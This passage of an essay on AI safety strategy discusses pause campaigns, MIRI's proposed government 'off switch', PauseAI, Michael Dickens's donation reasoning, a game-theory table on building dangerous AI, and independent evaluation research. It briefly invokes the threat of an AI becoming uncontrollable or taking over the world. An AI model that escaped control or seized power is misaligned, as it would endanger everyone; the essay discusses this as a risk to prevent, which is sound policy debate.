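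Ngo acknowledged that this has drawbacks. Advocates who put competence first try less hard to get their own person into power, and those who put legitimacy first find it harder to carry out their ideas when others disagree. He was recommending ways to achieve goals with less power rather than cleverer ways to gain it.

At first this approach needs little more than an audience, but it makes AI safer only if capable people act in time, and the skeptics among them wait for evidence. If AI goes from looking harmless to being uncontrollable within months, the evidence will come too late for anyone to set up an agency or pass a law. The attack on Hugging Face was about as clear a warning as anyone could expect without a disaster, yet by the end of November governments had imposed no binding limits in response. Checks on power therefore have to exist before the crisis, which means persuading lawmakers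 who don't yet see the need for them.

### How a campaign could lead to a halt

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) contrasts two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that takes over the world. One is to build a safer machine that takes over first, and the other is to avoid building the dangerous one. Grace complains that people who happily accept enormous difficulties in alignment research dismiss slowing down as too hard.

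She also doubted that economic pressure makes technologies inevitable. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. This is good evidence that a valuable technology can go undeveloped for years when few people are working on it, but weaker evidence that anyone can stop AI, which companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop.

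MIRI's *The Problem* calls for an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over what goes into making it, until scientists agree that they can build it safely. As a first step, MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" by identifying developers, tracking the hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settling in advance who can order a shutdown. MIRI hopes that people who oppose a full ban will still support an off switch, because it would also help with smaller accidents, such as AI systems that get stuck in a loop and slow down the internet.

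PauseAI, a volunteer network with groups in more than 15 countries, tries to make governments want this. Its leaders say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. They hope to organize enough voters to make it politically safe for politicians to act. As more countries adopt rules, holding out should become harder, and a crisis might then give governments the chance to sign a treaty.

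Organized voters are a form of power, but no founder or director controls how they vote. The campaign also needs these voters only until governments have a treaty they will enforce.

### Dickens's reasons for funding it

In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Michael Dickens (2025) explains why he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which is separate from the international network. He calls campaigning for a global ban on unsafe AI a bad plan, but less bad than any other he has heard. He doesn't expect a pause, milder regulation or alignment research to work, and thinks that if people survive, it will mostly be by luck. He puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50%.

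His main reason is that nobody knows how to write safety rules that would make superintelligence safe, so the best law would stop people from building it until somebody knows how. A pause would also leave time to work on problems other than misalignment, such as misuse. He admits he has no strong argument for ranking pause campaigns first.

A year earlier, Dickens had built a rough model to compare donations to research with donations to policy work. It treats a donation like a vote, which matters only if it breaks a tie. His median guess was that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that people would spend $1 billion. He was very unsure of both figures, so a donation had some chance of making the difference. With his numbers, policy work was about three times as cost-effective as research. Research did better if there was close to a 50% chance of solving alignment without government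 intervention. Dickens said he had made up the numbers and had decided to fund policy work before he built the model, so it helps explain his choice but gives little independent support for it.

He has better evidence on protests. After reviewing the research, he became fairly confident that peaceful protests help, though the best studies covered nationwide protests and he found no good evidence on small ones. Protests about AI safety have been small. PauseAI said in 2026 that the largest so far, in London, had drawn 300 people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office.

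In November 2025 Dickens saw no big visible effects yet. That May, PauseAI US had organized letters to Congress against the freeze on state AI laws that the Senate later rejected. But many state officials in both parties also opposed the freeze, so the letters may have made no difference. These organizations are tiny, so a lack of results so far doesn't show that a larger campaign would fail. PauseAI US, for example, had three staff and a projected yearly budget of $440,000, according to its fundraising post *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*.

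### A broader movement

The public already dislikes where AI is heading. In an AI Policy Institute poll run before the end of 2024, 56% of voters said it would be good if AI progress slowed significantly, and 27% disagreed. Transformer cites an NBC News poll from early 2026 in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than they viewed ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. But it also cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI.

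Transformer therefore argues that the AI safety movement should join people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centers. Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, says talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest. He sees the other complaints as symptoms of the same problem, which is that unaccountable investors and executives are concentrating power.

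Anton Leicht objects that a movement trying to address everyone's worries will end up dropping existential risk. Demands that rally a crowd don't always make good policy, and he fears that a badly run movement could waste the field's expert credibility and the vague public support that already exists for regulation. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever organized groups turn up will shape the law.

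The midterms gave each of them some support. Anger about data centers influenced votes, as McCoy would expect, but the restrictions that cities passed applied to buildings and did not require safety tests. Limiting data centers might still slow AI by making computing power scarcer, unless companies build them elsewhere.

A mass movement also can't choose everyone who joins it. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but its opponents can still use such cases against it.

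### What a halt would demand of governments

A halt aims at much the same result as a pivotal act, but governments would bring it about openly and together. They would need more power over AI than any company has. Anthropic can hold back its own models, but a government with an off switch could hold back everyone's. It might also quietly let its own military laboratory continue. MIRI thinks that making superintelligence safe could take several generations of researchers, in which case governments would have to use this power well for decades. In the break-even condition, the campaigners' aims would matter less, but *w* would depend on the governments.

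Dickens thinks people exaggerate the danger of authoritarian control. He suggests that rules on AI chips as strict as the American rules on pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people can turn into methamphetamine, would be enough to slow and monitor hardware development. Pharmacies check buyers' identities and record what they buy, and few people consider this authoritarian. The comparison works for a national register of chips, but less well for MIRI's plan, in which inspectors would have to see inside other countries' most secret facilities. Dickens accepts that governments might keep the restrictions long after they were useful, but thinks the risk is worth taking.

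Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made a different objection to Grace's essay. He expected efforts to slow AI to hold back the most careful developers more than the others. For example, if the public demanded limits on computing power for companies building AGI, they might apply to companies with AGI safety teams but not to those that dismiss the idea of AGI and say they just make powerful tools. He also worried about creating an overhang, and preferred to spend his limited time on alignment.

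Shah's point, like Scott Alexander's, is a strong argument against boycotts and shaming, but a much weaker one against a law that covers every training run above a certain size, whatever the company calls its product. Protesters can avoid the problem too. One demand at the March protest was that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else did. A careful company could make that commitment without losing its place.

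Researchers might get around a size limit by finding ways to do more with less computing power. One commenter on Grace's essay guessed, without much confidence, that banning training runs costing more than $10 million would make AGI arrive slightly sooner.

### Refusing the work

Ngo's advice to choose as if for a much wider group implies that, when choosing jobs and companies, people should decline work they would not want everyone in a similar position to do. This does not require holding office or winning votes, and it works by leaving a dangerous project short of people or competitors.

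Grace's essay includes a game that shows how the rule changes the argument that someone else would do it anyway. Two developers each decide whether to build a dangerous AI, at a cost of one unit. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose ten units. If there is no disaster, a developer that built alone takes ten units from the other. On average, one developer can expect:

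| | Its rival holds back | Its rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −10 |
| It builds | −1 | −6 |

If the rival will certainly build, the developer should build too, because losing six units is better than losing ten. But suppose the rival might reason the same way and so make the same choice, and will build otherwise. Building then loses six units either way. Holding back loses nothing if the rival also holds back and ten if it builds, so with a 50% chance of each, the average loss is five. Holding back is therefore better whenever the chance that the rival reasons the same way is above 40%.

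Grace chose the payoffs for illustration, and extinction would be far worse than losing ten times the cost of building. The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure, and Wei Dai suspects that few people reason alike. Developers can reduce the guesswork by announcing that they will hold back if others do, which gives a rival a reason to match them even if it reasons differently.

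Refusal by employees matters more if worried people make up a large part of a scarce workforce. Suppose 100 people can do some specialized work and 40 of them would refuse it. A company that needs 50 specialists can still hire them from the other 60, but one that needs 80 will be 20 short. Safety-minded researchers were probably scarce enough to matter when they helped build the first chatbots. They are a much smaller part of the industry now, so their refusal would slow it less.

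The drawback is that worried people would then be absent when companies make decisions. A critic of Dickens imagined a world in which nobody who cared about alignment had founded an AI company. The leaders would be Meta, China's Baidu and a Google without DeepMind. They would be one to five years behind today's companies and have little interest in alignment. He wasn't sure the extra years would have been worth it, since safety researchers might not have known how to use them.

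Following the rule doesn't always mean staying out. Someone who asks what everyone like her should do might not want all of them to leave the teams that can delay a dangerous model. She could refuse to make models more capable and still take a job testing them. But the two kinds of work are hard to tell apart, as researchers found with RLHF.

### Research outside the companies

Outside researchers need money and sometimes access to models. Their work makes AI safer when somebody with power uses it, whether that is Anthropic, a Chinese lab or a government inspector.

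Research can also help people agree that there is a problem. Another commenter on Grace's essay argued that showing skeptics a real threat would help every strategy, including a halt, much more than controversial speculation would. He recalled that President Obama asked his scientific advisers about *Superintelligence* and concluded that it described no immediate threat. Palisade Research now shows policymakers what AI systems can do in cyberattacks, and these demonstrations are harder to dismiss than a book. Dickens likes this work but points out that nobody can demonstrate an AI capable of causing extinction until it is too late.

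The people with power may also ignore the research. Dickens wrote in 2024 that METR's most obvious route to making AI safer depended on companies letting it test their models and stopping when it found a danger. He doubted they would stop, and saw more promise in METR developing tests that lawmakers could write into regulation. METR has had much better access since then, but it still can't make a company act on what it finds.

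Researchers outside AI companies may still depend on them for access, funding or their next job. Ngo has since argued that AGI companies heavily "captured" AI safety, and that the field can't reliably improve the world until it gets better at dealing with people working against it. He resigned his membership of Constellation, a Berkeley research center where many people in the field work.

### Whether like-minded people must hold power

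One of Ngo's readers did not expect competent officials or a more legitimate movement to help much. He thought success would need something much closer to having "our" people in power, meaning people with a rare combination of qualities.

Ngo replied that the reader had been forced into this conclusion by a mistaken analysis of how likely catastrophe is. He thought human biases tend to make people who expect doom overrate strategies for gaining power. The reader answered that his view depended on why he expected catastrophe rather than how strongly, and that his own biases pushed him away from seeking power. Ngo's claim about bias can't resolve the disagreement, because a biased person may still be right.

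His better argument is that feeling obliged to *ensure* a good outcome drives people to seek control. He advised against thinking this way "unless you're literally the US President (and maybe not even then)". He wanted people to contribute in ways that would improve the odds if the wider world cooperated.

The two attitudes can lead to different choices. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40%. One plan has a 3% chance of eliminating the risk by putting the right people in control, so it reduces the risk by 1.2 percentage points on average. A modest law would reduce it by two points. The law is better even before counting the opposition that the first plan would provoke, but someone who insists on a sufficient plan will reject the law because it leaves a 38% risk.

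Even a small contribution has some chance of making the difference, because nobody knows how much is needed. Dickens compares this to voting. If everyone did know, and the world was going to fail by a wide margin, it would be right to object that small improvements achieve nothing.

Both sides cite historical examples. Dickens cites a 1968 article by James Thomson, a former official, on how the United States got into the Vietnam War. As Dickens summarizes it, officials with doubts put off speaking up until they had more influence, and then never used that influence. His critic replied that slavery ended because people like Abraham Lincoln gained power in a government that had protected it. But abolitionists had campaigned for decades before Lincoln was elected, and without them he might not have had the votes or a reason to act.

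Ngo's reader wanted even his own side's power to come with limits on its use from the start. He found it suspicious when people asked for trust now and promised to work out later what the power was for.
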